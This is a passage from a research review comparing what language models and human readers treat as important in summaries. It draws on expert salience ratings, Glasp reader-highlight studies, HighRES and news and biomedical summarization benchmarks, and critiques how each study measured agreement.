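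Genre conventions can give writers a shared idea of what belongs in a summary. Across all genres, people are the most salient type of entity on average, but in travel guides they rank fourth, behind places, plants and animals. Zeldes and Lin cite a guide to Oakland that mentions the novelists Amy Tan and Maya Angelou. None of the guide's five summaries names either writer, though a summary of a biography of either would have to name her. These results show that genre changes what people select, but not in which genres people agree most.

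A stated purpose should help for a similar reason, because the summarizer then knows whether to write for the swimmer or for the reader interested in the council's reasons. Daumé and Marcu suspected that this explains why people agree more when summarizing a collection of articles than a single one. Whoever assembled the collection had a particular interest in mind, and the choice of articles gives some indication of it. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't measure the effect.

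The evidence on expertise is also indirect. Daumé and Marcu's participants agreed less with the published abstracts than with one another, perhaps because the abstract writers knew more about the products. But those writers had also read the whole review, while the participants saw only two sentences. Expertise could even reduce agreement if specialists in different areas notice different things.

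### Comparing a model with the human ceiling

Suppose a model's importance ratings have an average correlation of 0.3 with those of individual people. The model is a poor substitute for another person if people's ratings correlate with one another at 0.6, but if they correlate at only 0.2, the model predicts a person's ratings better than another person does. Calling agreement between people a "ceiling" is therefore a little misleading, because a model can exceed it by capturing what people's ratings have in common without adding much variation of its own.

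Averaging people's ratings makes this clearer. Ana may rate the distance to the next pool highly because she has no car, and Ben may care about the opening date because he likes local history. Such individual preferences partly cancel out in an average over several people, while the importance that everyone gives to the closure remains. If all the ratings have the same spread, a model's correlation with the average of *k* people is

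correlation with the average = *r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

where *r* is the model's average correlation with one person and *ρ* is the average correlation between two people. The same formula works for a person whose ratings are not part of the average, with *ρ* in place of *r*. For *r* = 0.3 and an average over five people, it gives:

| | People correlate at 0.6 | People correlate at 0.2 |
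|---|---|---|
| Model with one person | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model with the average of five people | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Another person with the average of five people | 0.73 | 0.33 |

In the right-hand column, the model correlates with the average at 0.50, while two individuals correlate with each other at only 0.20. Part of that difference comes from averaging, so the model should instead be compared with another person, who would correlate with the same average at 0.33. Using the wrong comparison can reverse the conclusion. Where people correlate with each other at 0.60, a model with an *r* of 0.55 would correlate with the average at 0.67. That is below the 0.73 another person would reach, but the model would appear to beat humans if 0.60 were used as the human ceiling.

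In GUM-SAGE, GPT-4o rated the salience of entities directly, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the scores from five human summaries, or 0.25 after it had seen three worked examples. The paper does not report how well one person's summary predicts the other four. However, its own method, which has language models write five summaries and counts which entities appear in them, reached 0.54 on the same documents. Disagreement among people therefore can't be the main reason for GPT-4o's low score.

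This also fits Trienes and colleagues' finding that what a model says is important is a poor guide to what it keeps in a summary. The comparison is imperfect because the program that matched entities to summaries also used clues such as entity type and position in the document. With a simpler matching program, the correlation was 0.38, still well above the correlation for GPT-4o's direct ratings.

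Average ratings are most useful when people differ in small, unrelated ways. If half the raters are swimmers who care about the protest and the distance to the next pool, and the other half care about the loss and the cracks, all four facts will have average ratings near the middle. A model could match those averages closely and still write a summary that suits neither group.

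## Do models keep what people rate as important?

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues compared the content of models' summaries with importance ratings from 18 experts and concluded that the two correlate only weakly. That conclusion is based on averages, and the results differed greatly between kinds of text. The models' summaries of meetings matched the experts' ratings about as well as the experts matched one another, but on abstracts of clinical trials, most models did no better than a program that selected content at random.

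### What survives a shorter word limit

Trienes and colleagues used four kinds of text:

| Text | Documents | Average length in words | Questions | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of clinical trials | 200 | 290 | 21 | 3 |
| Related-work sections of language-processing papers | 185 | 459 | 14 | 5 |
| Discussion sections of astrophysics papers | 106 | 703 | 13 | 5 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10,837 | 10 | 5 |

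A related-work section reviews earlier research on the paper's topic. Trienes and colleagues chose these sections partly because people seldom summarize them separately from the rest of the paper. The models' training data therefore probably contained few such summaries to imitate.

The 13 models were two versions of OLMo, seven of Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The newest was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each model wrote five summaries per document at each length, from 10 to 200 words. The researchers then measured what the summaries contained in four steps:

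1. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that they answered, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" The questions had to suit most documents of the same kind.
2. A program grouped questions that asked for the same information, and the researchers merged the remaining overlaps by hand.
3. A small version of Llama 3.1 answered each question from the full document and split its answer into single claims.
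4. An entailment model checked which of those claims each summary supported.

The result is a score called answerability:

*f*(*t*, *s*) = (1 / |*A*ₜ|) × Σ *e*(*a*, *s*)

Here *A*ₜ is the set of claims in the full document that answer question *t*. The value of *e*(*a*, *s*) is 1 if summary *s* supports claim *a* and 0 if it doesn't, so answerability is the share of those claims that the summary supports.

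One of the abstracts describes a trial of exercise-based rehabilitation for people with chronic Chagas cardiomyopathy, a heart disease. The answer to "What kind of patients were studied?" has four claims, which cover the disease, a measurement of heart function, the presence or absence of heart failure symptoms, and the stage of the disease. A 50-word summary mentions only the disease, so its answerability for this question is 1/4, or 25%.

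Most readers would say this summary does tell them what kind of patients took part. Answerability measures how much of the detail remains, so a summary can state the main point and still score low.

Averaging these scores over every document that answers the question gives one cell of a content salience map, a table with a row for each question and a column for each summary length. These are six of the 21 rows for GPT-4o's summaries of clinical trials:

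| What the question asks about | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main focus of the study | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Implications or recommendations | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Main intervention | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Intervention group compared with control group | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Study design or setting | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
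| Limitations | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o kept the focus of a trial even in very short summaries, but it mostly left out the study design until the summaries reached 100 words. Which parts it treated as more important also depended somewhat on length. At 50 words, the comparison between groups scored slightly higher than the study design, but at 200 words it scored clearly lower.

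GPT-4o did not always favour the topics that abstracts report most often. Its 50-word summaries kept 38% of the claims about side effects, which 26% of the abstracts described in any detail, but only 27% of the claims about study design, which appeared in 97% of abstracts.

Even in 200-word summaries of related-work sections, GPT-4o kept only 20% of the claims about which earlier studies those sections cite, and Llama 3.1 70B kept 7%. Copying the first 200 words of each section kept 42%. The models described the research area and its methods but mostly left out whose work it was, which a reader might well want to learn from a related-work section.

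### Stable summaries and less stable ratings

Observed salience hardly changed when a model summarized the same documents again. Question rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.98. But a baseline that selected content at random reached 0.92, so the model's consistency is less impressive than it looks. Random selection still produces similar rankings because averaging over 90 or more documents removes most of the chance variation, and some questions are easier than others to answer from almost any part of a text. For example, an abstract probably mentions the patients' condition in several sentences but may give the length of the trial only once.

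Comparing individual claims is a stricter test. When a model summarized the same document several times, its choices of which claims to include had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts. This is much better evidence that models select content consistently, at least when the randomness of their output is set fairly low, as it was here.

Different models also made similar choices. Newer and larger models agreed more closely with GPT-4o-mini, but models did not consistently agree more with others in their own family than with models from other families.

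The assumption that longer summaries keep the claims in shorter ones held better for some models than for others. Of the claims that appeared in any of GPT-4o's summaries of a document, 89% stayed in every longer summary after they first appeared. For the older version of OLMo, the figure was 64%, barely above the 60% for random selection. OLMo also failed to follow the length instructions, so its results are weak evidence of what it treats as important.

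To measure stated salience, the researchers asked the models to rate each question from 1 to 5. They did this five times, with the questions in a new order each time. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.20 for OLMo to 0.76 for GPT-4o. Comparing these figures with the 0.98 for observed salience exaggerates the difference, because observed salience is averaged over many documents, while each run gives only one whole-number rating per question. If we averaged GPT-4o's ratings over five runs, we would expect a correlation of about 0.94 with the average of another five.

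The correlation between what models said was important and what they kept in their summaries was 0.12 for OLMo, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, the highest of any model tested. Trienes and colleagues conclude that models can't report their own priorities through introspection.

But the two tasks also used different prompts. The rating prompt had the model imagine it was an expert summarizing for a typical reader in the field who would see only the summary. The summarization prompt set a word limit and didn't mention a reader. A person given those two prompts might also keep different information, so some of the gap may come from the prompts.

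### Agreement with the experts

The 18 experts were physicians for the clinical trials, graduate students and faculty for astrophysics, and graduate students for the other two kinds of text. They rated the same questions as the models on the same scale, and their instructions closely matched the models' rating prompt. A rating of 1 meant they would exclude the information, and a 5 meant the question was one of the first a summary should answer.

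Averaged over the four kinds of text, the highest correlation between a model's salience and the experts' ratings was 0.35 for observed salience (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.53 for stated salience (GPT-4o). Trienes and colleagues call these correlations weak to moderate, but the experts' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.37 with one another.

The results for each kind of text are in the paper's appendix. The table below uses the six models with separate results there and compares them with the experts and random selection:

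| Correlation with the experts' ratings | Another expert | GPT-4o, stated | Six models, observed | Random selection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related work | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

(Only four of the six models summarized the meetings. OLMo could not read such long inputs, and running GPT-4o on them would have cost too much.)

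For all four kinds of text, GPT-4o's direct ratings predicted an expert's ratings better than another expert's did. Calling this alignment weak is misleading, because even the average rating of a very large panel would correlate with one expert's ratings at only √*ρ*, where *ρ* is the average correlation between two experts. That comes to 0.77 for meetings, 0.68 for clinical trials, 0.51 for related work and 0.40 for astrophysics. GPT-4o's correlations were fairly close to the first three figures and slightly above the fourth, which is possible with only five experts and 13 questions.

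This success may have been fairly easy to achieve. Many of the questions ask about the "main" focus, findings or outcome, which anyone can guess a summary should include. GPT-4o could have matched the experts by knowing what research summaries usually contain, without being able to find the important facts in a particular document.

What the models kept is the better test, and the results differ by text. For meetings, the correlation between models and people was 0.51 to 0.59, close to the 0.60 between two experts and far above random selection. That is not weak, although Trienes and colleagues write that the correlation between models and people is weak for every dataset.

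In astrophysics, the models' summaries matched an expert's ratings better than another expert's ratings did, but this was easy to achieve because the experts agreed so little with each other. The correlations between pairs of astrophysicists averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so some pairs may well have ranked the questions in nearly opposite orders.

For related work, the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but so did random selection. Clinical trials are the only case in which the physicians agreed reasonably well with one another and the models clearly fell short of that level. Five of the six models also scored below random selection on clinical trials.

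Averages across datasets can also mislead here, because GPT-4o's average leaves out the meetings, where every model that took part did best. GPT-4o's observed salience has an average correlation of 0.25 with the experts, compared with 0.35 for Llama 3.1. On the other three kinds of text, Llama 3.1 averages about 0.27 and GPT-4o 0.24, the same as random selection.

### When a summary has little to leave out

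Random selection matches the experts as well as GPT-4o does, possibly because the summaries are long relative to the abstracts. Trienes and colleagues used 200-word summaries for the comparison with experts, and the average trial abstract has only 290 words. GPT-4o's 200-word summaries contained 81% of the answer claims on average, and copying the first 200 words of the abstract kept 68%. When a summary keeps nearly everything, differences between questions mostly reflect how much detail their answers contain.

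The models' advantage over random selection was larger when they had to leave more out. A 200-word summary is 69% as long as the average trial abstract and 44% as long as the average related-work section, and the models had little or no advantage on these texts. It is 28% as long as the average astrophysics text, where the models' correlations were 0.14 to 0.20 higher than random selection's. It is less than 2% as long as the average meeting transcript, where they were 0.35 to 0.43 higher.

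This pattern suggests that models select what experts value when the task requires real selection. It is far from proof, because it comes from only four kinds of text, which also differ in subject and style.

There is also evidence against this explanation. If the 200-word limit had made the models' good priorities harder to detect, shorter summaries of the trials should have matched the physicians better. But the correlations for clinical trials stayed about the same when Trienes and colleagues tried all five lengths and three ways of combining them. They had chosen 200 words because it gave the highest correlation on average, so the choice favoured the models.

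Some of the disagreement about clinical trials therefore seems to be real. All three physicians gave the comparison between the intervention and control groups the top rating of 5. In 50-word summaries, GPT-4o kept 30% of the claims about this comparison, but it kept 74% of the claims about implications and recommendations, which the physicians rated 2.0 on average.

### What the expert ratings can't tell us

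The experts rated types of question, not facts in particular documents. Each question came with one example answer from a randomly chosen document, and the experts assumed the document they were summarizing would contain such information.

Suppose two trials report side effects, a few mild headaches in one and several deaths in the other. A good summary has to mention the deaths but could leave out the headaches. The experts, however, could give side effects only one rating, which would apply to both trials. A model that mentioned only the deaths would get a middling observed score, and so would one that mentioned only the headaches. The study can therefore show whether models generally prefer the right kinds of information, but not whether they recognize what is important in a given text.

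The proposition data from Zeldes and colleagues would suit that second question better because its scores apply to individual documents. Zeldes and colleagues plan to evaluate models on it.

The questions also came from models. GPT-4o wrote them from summaries by GPT-4o, Mistral and Llama 3.1, so the questions were unlikely to cover information that all three usually left out. The experts rated only these questions, so the correlations don't reflect anything else they might have wanted in a summary, and the real disagreement could be larger than it appears.

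Another problem is that some questions overlap. The list for clinical trials has separate questions about the patient population, the participants' characteristics, and how the researchers selected and divided them, so one sentence in a summary could raise the answerability of all three. The experts were told to focus on the core of each question and not to worry about overlap, but the entailment model counted every supported claim.

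The correlations are also noisy because there were few questions. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of ten questions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.33. For 21 questions, the standard deviation is 0.22. Averaging over several experts reduces this noise only partly, because they all rated the same questions. The difference between 0.25 for Llama 3.1 and 0.31 for random selection on clinical trials is therefore too small to mean anything. The strong result for meetings is more convincing because the gap is large and appears for all four models, but it still depends on ten questions.

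Finally, the study compares what people rate as important with what models include in their summaries. Trienes and colleagues note that people's ratings may not reflect how they write summaries, and the experts in the study didn't write any. If people's ratings predicted their own summaries no better than GPT-4o's ratings predicted its summaries, a correlation of 0.35 between experts' ratings and models' summaries would be unremarkable.

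The GUM-SAGE results give some reason to take this possibility seriously. GUM-SAGE measured importance using human summaries, and model-written summaries predicted it far better than GPT-4o's ratings did. In the expert study, people rated importance, and GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs better than any model's summaries did. In both studies, models matched people more closely when they did the same task. This is only a hint, because the two studies used very different units. A proper test would require the same people to both rate the information in a document and summarize it.

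### Would newer models do better?

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. There is some reason to expect better ratings from the newer models, because on average GPT-4o's stated salience was more consistent than OLMo's and correlated better with the experts' ratings (0.53 compared with 0.16).

Observed salience improved much less. On the three kinds of text that both models summarized, the average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.25 for OLMo's summaries and 0.24 for GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o was much more capable and followed the length limits far better. We can't assume that a newer model's summaries will match the experts' ratings better just because its own ratings do.

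In their later word-level study, Zhou and colleagues also found that language models have similar priorities, which differ sharply from those of older summarization methods. But their models clustered more by family than by size, while Trienes and colleagues had found no consistent similarity within families. The difference in units of analysis may explain this, since models from the same family could use similar wording without selecting the same facts. Agreement among models doesn't show that their priorities match people's.

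Other evidence about how models compare with people mostly concerns the quality of whole summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists three observations behind the view that language models have largely solved summarization: people prefer the models' summaries overall, language models acting as judges rate these summaries above human references, and the summaries contain fewer unsupported statements than the references. All three could be true of a model that reports the authors' recommendations but leaves out the comparison readers wanted.

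## Do models pick the sentences that readers highlight?

In June 2026, two researchers at Glasp, which makes software for highlighting passages on web pages, reported that language models predict people's highlights less well than a rule that picks the first sentences of the page. But in their later studies, which used a different prompt and different pages, models clearly beat that rule. One model predicted what a group of readers had highlighted about as well as a single reader's highlights did.

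### What a highlight records

A highlight marks the source text directly. If someone highlights the sentence about the pool's £180,000 loss in the Harwick item, nobody has to decide whether "money troubles" in a summary means the same thing. Highlights therefore avoid most of the alignment errors that affect comparisons between summaries. Some errors remain because web pages change and a program has to find the highlighted words in the current text. Readers who highlight a whole paragraph also mark sentences they may not have cared about.

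A highlight doesn't always indicate importance. Anyone summarizing the Harwick item has to mention the pool's closure, but a reader who already knows about it might highlight only the distance to the next pool, because they need somewhere to swim on Saturday.

Some people highlight better than others. *A closer look at students' knowledge of effective learning strategies* reports that students vary widely in how well they select relevant information. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* found that more on-screen highlighting was associated with better comprehension only up to a point, perhaps because heavy highlighting doesn't separate the important ideas from the rest.

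Highlights also partly reflect where the reader is on the page. In *Reading Position Is the Baseline to Beat* (2026), Glasp researchers Nakayashiki and Watanabe tried to predict a reader's second highlight from the first. The five sentences just below the first highlight included the second 47% of the time, compared with 26% for the five sentences most popular with other readers. But popularity better predicted all of a reader's later highlights taken together.

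### Highlights made on request

*HighRES* (Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos, 2019) used highlights to evaluate summaries without relying on a single reference summary. For each of 50 BBC news articles, ten crowdworkers highlighted up to 30 words, slightly more than the reference summaries' average of 24. They could mark anything from single words to whole paragraphs. The instructions suggested looking for who, what, when, where, why and how, but didn't require it.

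The HighRES workers' agreement on which words to highlight, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was only 0.19, and ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 between articles. Spala and colleagues found a similar agreement of 0.16 for highlighted sentences, even though their workers had less specific instructions. The combined highlights of ten people covered 38% of the average article, and about a third of the highlights were in its second half.

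Hardy and colleagues then showed judges each article with the highlights as a heat map, where darker words were those that more people had marked. The judges rated from 1 to 100 whether a summary contained all the important information (recall) and only important information (precision). Other judges rated the same summaries using the plain article or the reference summary. The two systems, TConvS2S and PtGen, predate prompted language models. This table shows how far TConvS2S's average rating was above PtGen's:

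| What the judges compared the summary with | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted article | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Plain article | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Reference summary | 2.5 | −1.8 |

The highlights made the difference between the systems larger but not necessarily more accurate, because the judges may simply have rewarded summaries that contained the words with the darkest highlighting.

Hardy and colleagues also concluded that highlights made the judges more consistent, but the evidence for this is weak. They divided the standard deviation of the ratings by the average rating, and this ratio fell with highlights in four of six comparisons. But the average rating rose in all six, which lowers the ratio even if the judges disagree as much as before. Multiplying the reported ratios by the average ratings suggests that the standard deviation rose in five of the six. For the recall of TConvS2S,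 it rose from about 34 points to 40.

They also tried a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to highlighted words. It scored PtGen above TConvS2S on recall, the opposite of the judges' ranking, because PtGen copies more of the article's wording. Highlights remove the need to align two summaries, but someone still has to decide whether a reworded summary contains the highlighted content.

### The June 2026 study

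The HighRES workers highlighted because someone paid them to. Glasp's users highlight for their own purposes, with no instructions or word limit. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Selection, Not Salience*, wanted to know whether a user's past highlights could help predict new ones. Their sentence experiment covered 867 readers and 60 web pages, for a total of 1,011 pairs of a reader and a page. It had two stages:

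1. A method with no information about the reader picked candidate sentences, ten in the main analysis.
2. A program reordered the candidates by how similar their meaning was to the reader's highlights on other pages.

They compared five methods for the first stage. The position rule took the first ten sentences, and a centrality method took the sentences closest in meaning to the page as a whole. The language model received the numbered sentences and returned those that a typical reader would be most likely to highlight. The table shows what share of a reader's highlights appeared among the ten candidates:

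| How the candidates were chosen | Run with GPT-4o-mini | Run with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Other readers' highlights | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Position | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Centrality | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Language model | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The models were only slightly better than random selection at picking the sentences that readers highlighted, and GPT-5.5 barely improved on the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. Using other readers' highlights worked best, but that method had the advantage of drawing on people's marks on the same page.

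A reader's history might seem useful in the second stage only because it favours sentences that anyone would highlight. As a control, Nakayashiki and Watanabe repeated the reordering with the history of someone else who had highlighted the same page. They scored both orders with average precision, which is higher when the highlighted sentences are closer to the top. For example, if a reader highlights two sentences and a method ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75.

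Reordering the language model's candidates by a reader's own history scored only 0.015 higher than reordering them by the other person's, and the 95% confidence interval included zero (−0.007 to 0.038). It also scored 0.05 lower than leaving the candidates in the model's original order. This wasn't because the model had missed too many highlights, since reordering by personal history lowered the score even more when the candidates came from other readers' highlights, by 0.118 with ten candidates and 0.135 with twenty.

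Personal history was much more useful for predicting which pages someone would highlight. In a separate experiment with 489 readers, predictions from a reader's own history had an average precision of 0.529, compared with 0.360 for another reader's history. When the alternatives were pages on similar topics, the scores were 0.411 and 0.292. The companion paper *Personal Salience* (2026) found that, within pages, a reader's history helped to pick out their highlights from passages that somebody had already highlighted (0.397, compared with 0.254 for another reader's history), but hardly helped to find them among all the sentences.

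These results support using highlights as evidence of salience, because whether a sentence gets highlighted depends more on the sentence than on any stable taste of the reader. They are weaker evidence of what models treat as important, because the prompt asked the models to predict readers' behaviour. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also didn't tune the prompt or give the models examples.

The choice of pages may also have mattered. In *The Long Tail, Not the Front Page* (2026), which covered 284 pages from the same platform, the position rule's average precision was about 0.29 on established pages but 0.39 on the most popular recent ones. A sample of 60 pages could easily favour or disadvantage the position rule.

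Readers may also have influenced one another, because Glasp can show people what others have highlighted. Copying would make other readers' highlights look like a better predictor than they are. If early readers mostly marked the opening, copying would also make the position rule look more accurate. The display is off by default, and the company says few people turn it on, but Nakayashiki and Watanabe treat readers' independence as an assumption. Readers' low agreement, described below, suggests that copying wasn't common.

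### Later studies reverse the result

In July, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) reported in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* that the June result did not hold on a new set of 120 pages, each with at least 12 readers. This time they tried to predict the 15% of sentences highlighted by the most readers, rather than one person's highlights. They gave GPT-5.4 two instructions and counted how many of these sentences were among its top ten.

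With the June instruction, which asked what people would highlight, GPT-5.4 found four percentage points more of the highlighted sentences than the position rule did, but the confidence interval included zero. When the prompt instead asked it to rank the sentences by importance so that the page could be compressed, its advantage was ten points (5 to 15). Asking about importance therefore predicted highlights better than asking about highlights directly. The new prompt can't fully explain the improvement since June, because GPT-5.4 no longer lost to the position rule even with the June instruction. A stronger model can't fully explain it either, because GPT-5.5 lost to the rule in June.

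Highlighted sentences tend to be long and near the start of the page, so a model could match readers' choices by preferring such sentences. To rule this out, the July study compared each highlighted sentence with unhighlighted sentences of similar length and position on the same page. When GPT-5.4 kept a fifth of each page, it kept 38% of the highlighted sentences and 20% of the similar ones. Averaged by page, the difference was 19.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 21.3 for Claude Opus 5. As expected, it was only 0.3 points for a rule that selects sentences by position. For Luhn's 1958 word-counting method, it was 8.8 points, nearly half the difference for GPT-5.4.

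On the 92 pages where at least one reader had highlighted enough sentences for a fair comparison, a single reader scored 0.182, GPT-5.4 scored 0.184 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.230. By this test, the models identified what the group had highlighted about as well as another person did.

Glasp also publishes popular highlights on pages that search engines can read, so the models' training data may include some of them. In that case, both models should do better on pages with older highlights. GPT-5.4 did, but Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse, so there is no clear sign that memorized highlights explain the result.

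### What the models still miss

*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap*, from August, and *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?*, from October, both also by Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), used the importance prompt and tested more models. They split each page's readers into two halves and used one half's most-highlighted sentences as the target. The scores are average precision, and the two columns cover different pages:

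| | August (112 pages) | October (215 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Position rule | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| Best single language model | 0.348 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.374 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Several models combined, plus position | 0.363 | 0.393 |
| The other half of the readers | 0.444 | 0.514 |

All five models in the August study beat the position rule. The weakest, GPT-5.4, scored 0.311. In October, asking the models what a typical reader would highlight again lowered their scores, by 0.041 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.036 for Claude Opus 5.5, but both still scored about 0.33, well above the position rule.

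The models do worse than half the readers taken as a group, but this is a demanding comparison because the readers' individual preferences partly cancel out. The typical page in August had 19 readers, so half is nine or ten people. Comparing a model with a single reader is fairer, and the July study found no clear difference between the two.

A much smaller model did better, which is a stronger reason to think the large models are missing something. In October, Nakayashiki and Watanabe trained a model with three billion parameters on readers' highlights, and it scored 0.435 on the same 215 pages. On 131 new pages, it scored 0.366, compared with 0.303 for the seven large models combined with position. The text therefore contains clues to what people highlight that the large models' importance rankings don't capture. Some of the small model's advantage may come from familiarity, since 120 of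 the 131 new pages came from websites also in its training data.

The large models also agree with each other much more than readers do. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares 14 sentences from each model or reader on a typical page of 70 sentences. Two readers shared 4.1 of these sentences, compared with 3.5 expected from position and length alone. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7, compared with 5.9 expected. None of the 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another.

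Part of this contrast comes from the method. The models contributed their top 14 sentences, while readers who had highlighted more than 14 contributed a random selection. Treating the models the same way halved the gap. All the models had also received the same instruction, while the readers had received none.

The same two employees of the platform wrote all of these Glasp studies, and the reader data is private. There are few independent comparisons, and they measure something slightly different. *OrderSum* (2025) had GPT-4o extract sentences and used ROUGE to score them against reference summaries rather than reader highlights. GPT-4o's selections scored slightly lower than the first three sentences on CNN/DailyMail news articles, but higher on BBC news, how-to guides and medical papers.

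*Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025) looked at papers about the harm done by invasive species and compared the sentences that human assessors had marked as evidence with those a language model chose. A small model trained to imitate the language model's choices scored 0.91 against them on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 against the assessors' choices. Training on the assessors' choices raised the score against them to only 0.54, possibly because many researchers had marked the evidence and had not done so consistently.

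## What kinds of content do models keep or drop that people do not?

Researchers have found the clearest difference in medicine. When summarizing clinical research, several language models drop the limits of a finding, such as the dose or the trial's length, more often than expert writers do. The evidence for news, other science and short fiction is weaker, and much of it comes from models that are several years old.

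### News

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked readers to compare three systems' summaries of 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles. One was a version of GPT-3 that followed plain instructions. The other two, BRIO and T0, had been trained on summaries from standard news datasets. Three readers compared the summaries of each article, and a majority chose GPT-3's as the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. BRIO's figures were 36% and 20%.

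The summaries also differed in content. For a CNN article about mortgages, BRIO's summary included the exact average rate (5.09%) and the week it applied to. GPT-3 left out both and wrote that rates had fallen slightly but were still well above last year's. It also wrote that the US central bank was raising interest rates to control inflation, which wasn't in BRIO's summary.

Goyal and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 gave fewer specific details but a fuller overview. Their evidence was a count of named entities, which included dates and percentages. GPT-3's CNN summaries had 10.5 per 100 words and BRIO's had 12.9. But GPT-3's summaries were also longer, at about 68 words compared with 58, so both systems included about seven entities per summary. In the one-sentence BBC summaries, GPT-3 included slightly more named entities than BRIO did. GPT-3 seems to have added general context more than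 it removed details.

This comparison tells us little about people, because nobody wrote summaries of these articles for it. BRIO imitates the human references in its training data, but those references are a poor guide to what people select. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, explain that one standard dataset, CNN/DailyMail, uses the bullet points that the websites printed with each article. Another, XSum, uses the bold opening of BBC articles. Crowdworkers rated these references and the summaries of another GPT-3 model, Instruct Davinci, from 1 to 5 for relevance, which means how well a summary selects the important content:

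| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci | 4.60 | 4.28 |
| Dataset references | 3.94 | 3.00 |

One article was about a Hermès handbag. The reference summary described the bag as a good investment and Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham as fans of the brand, but it left out the £140,000 price. Instruct Davinci's summary included the price and left out the celebrities.

For a fairer comparison, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues hired six freelance writers to summarize 100 of the articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. The freelancer who summarized the handbag article mentioned both the price and the bag's celebrity owners. Instruct Davinci wrote summaries of about the same length, and six annotators compared 100 pairs. Overall, they liked both kinds equally. The model had seemed better than people largely because it was compared with bullet points and opening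 sentences.

The annotators also judged which summary in each pair contained more facts. The researchers had expected the freelancers to include more facts because they paraphrased more freely, but the annotators chose the more heavily paraphrased summary only 51% of the time. This suggests that the model and the freelancers included about the same number of facts, though not necessarily the same ones. The annotators' preferences varied so much that they agreed on which summary was better overall only slightly more often than chance would predict (an alpha of 0.07). One annotator, who also wrote some of the freelance summaries, preferred the model's 57% of the time.

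The later QAPyramid study did check facts, and GPT-4 and BRIO scored about the same, but an overall score can't show whether a model favours context over figures.

### One-line summaries of research papers

Review articles sometimes include a sentence in a bibliography entry to explain what the cited paper contributed. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collected 35,626 of these notes, mostly on highly cited papers in biology and medicine, and paired each with the paper's abstract in a dataset called BiomedTLDR. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) then summarized the abstracts: Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Qwen3. The prompt included five examples and the length of the human note.

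To find out which parts of an abstract each summary drew on, Lyu and Ke had a program label each of its sentences as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. They then traced the summary's words back to these parts. If "mice" makes up 4% of the words in the methods, 1% of those in the results, and appears nowhere else, then each "mice" in the summary counts as 80% methods and 20% results.

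People and models both took the most words from the results and the fewest from the statement of the study's objective. This is some evidence against a large difference in the kinds of content they select, but the method can't assign words to a section if they don't appear in the abstract. Those words made up 46% of human summaries and between 33% and 40% of the models' summaries. If a researcher described a method in their own words, the description would not be counted as methods content.

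Many of the papers had notes from more than one researcher, so Lyu and Ke could also compare people with one another. Two researchers' notes on the same paper averaged 0.27 on ROUGE-1. Gemma 3 scored 0.26 against the researchers' notes, and the other models scored between 0.22 and 0.25. On METEOR, another word-matching measure, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than a second researcher (0.25 versus 0.22). Lyu and Ke concluded that some models identify important information as well as experts do.

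This conclusion is doubtful for DeepSeek-R1 because its summaries averaged 60 words, while the human notes averaged 25. Gemma 3 is a better test because its summaries averaged 29 words. They matched a researcher's wording nearly as well as another researcher's notes did, and they included about as many named entities per summary as people's notes did (1.3 versus 1.4).

The researchers may have wanted something that isn't in the abstract. One abstract describes the search for a gene region on cattle chromosome 14 that affects milk production. The review author wrote that the paper shows how to use extensive pedigree records to map such regions precisely in farm animals, and mentioned neither milk nor the chromosome. The author knew the field and was writing for readers of a review, while the models had only the abstract.

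### Missing facts and missing qualifications

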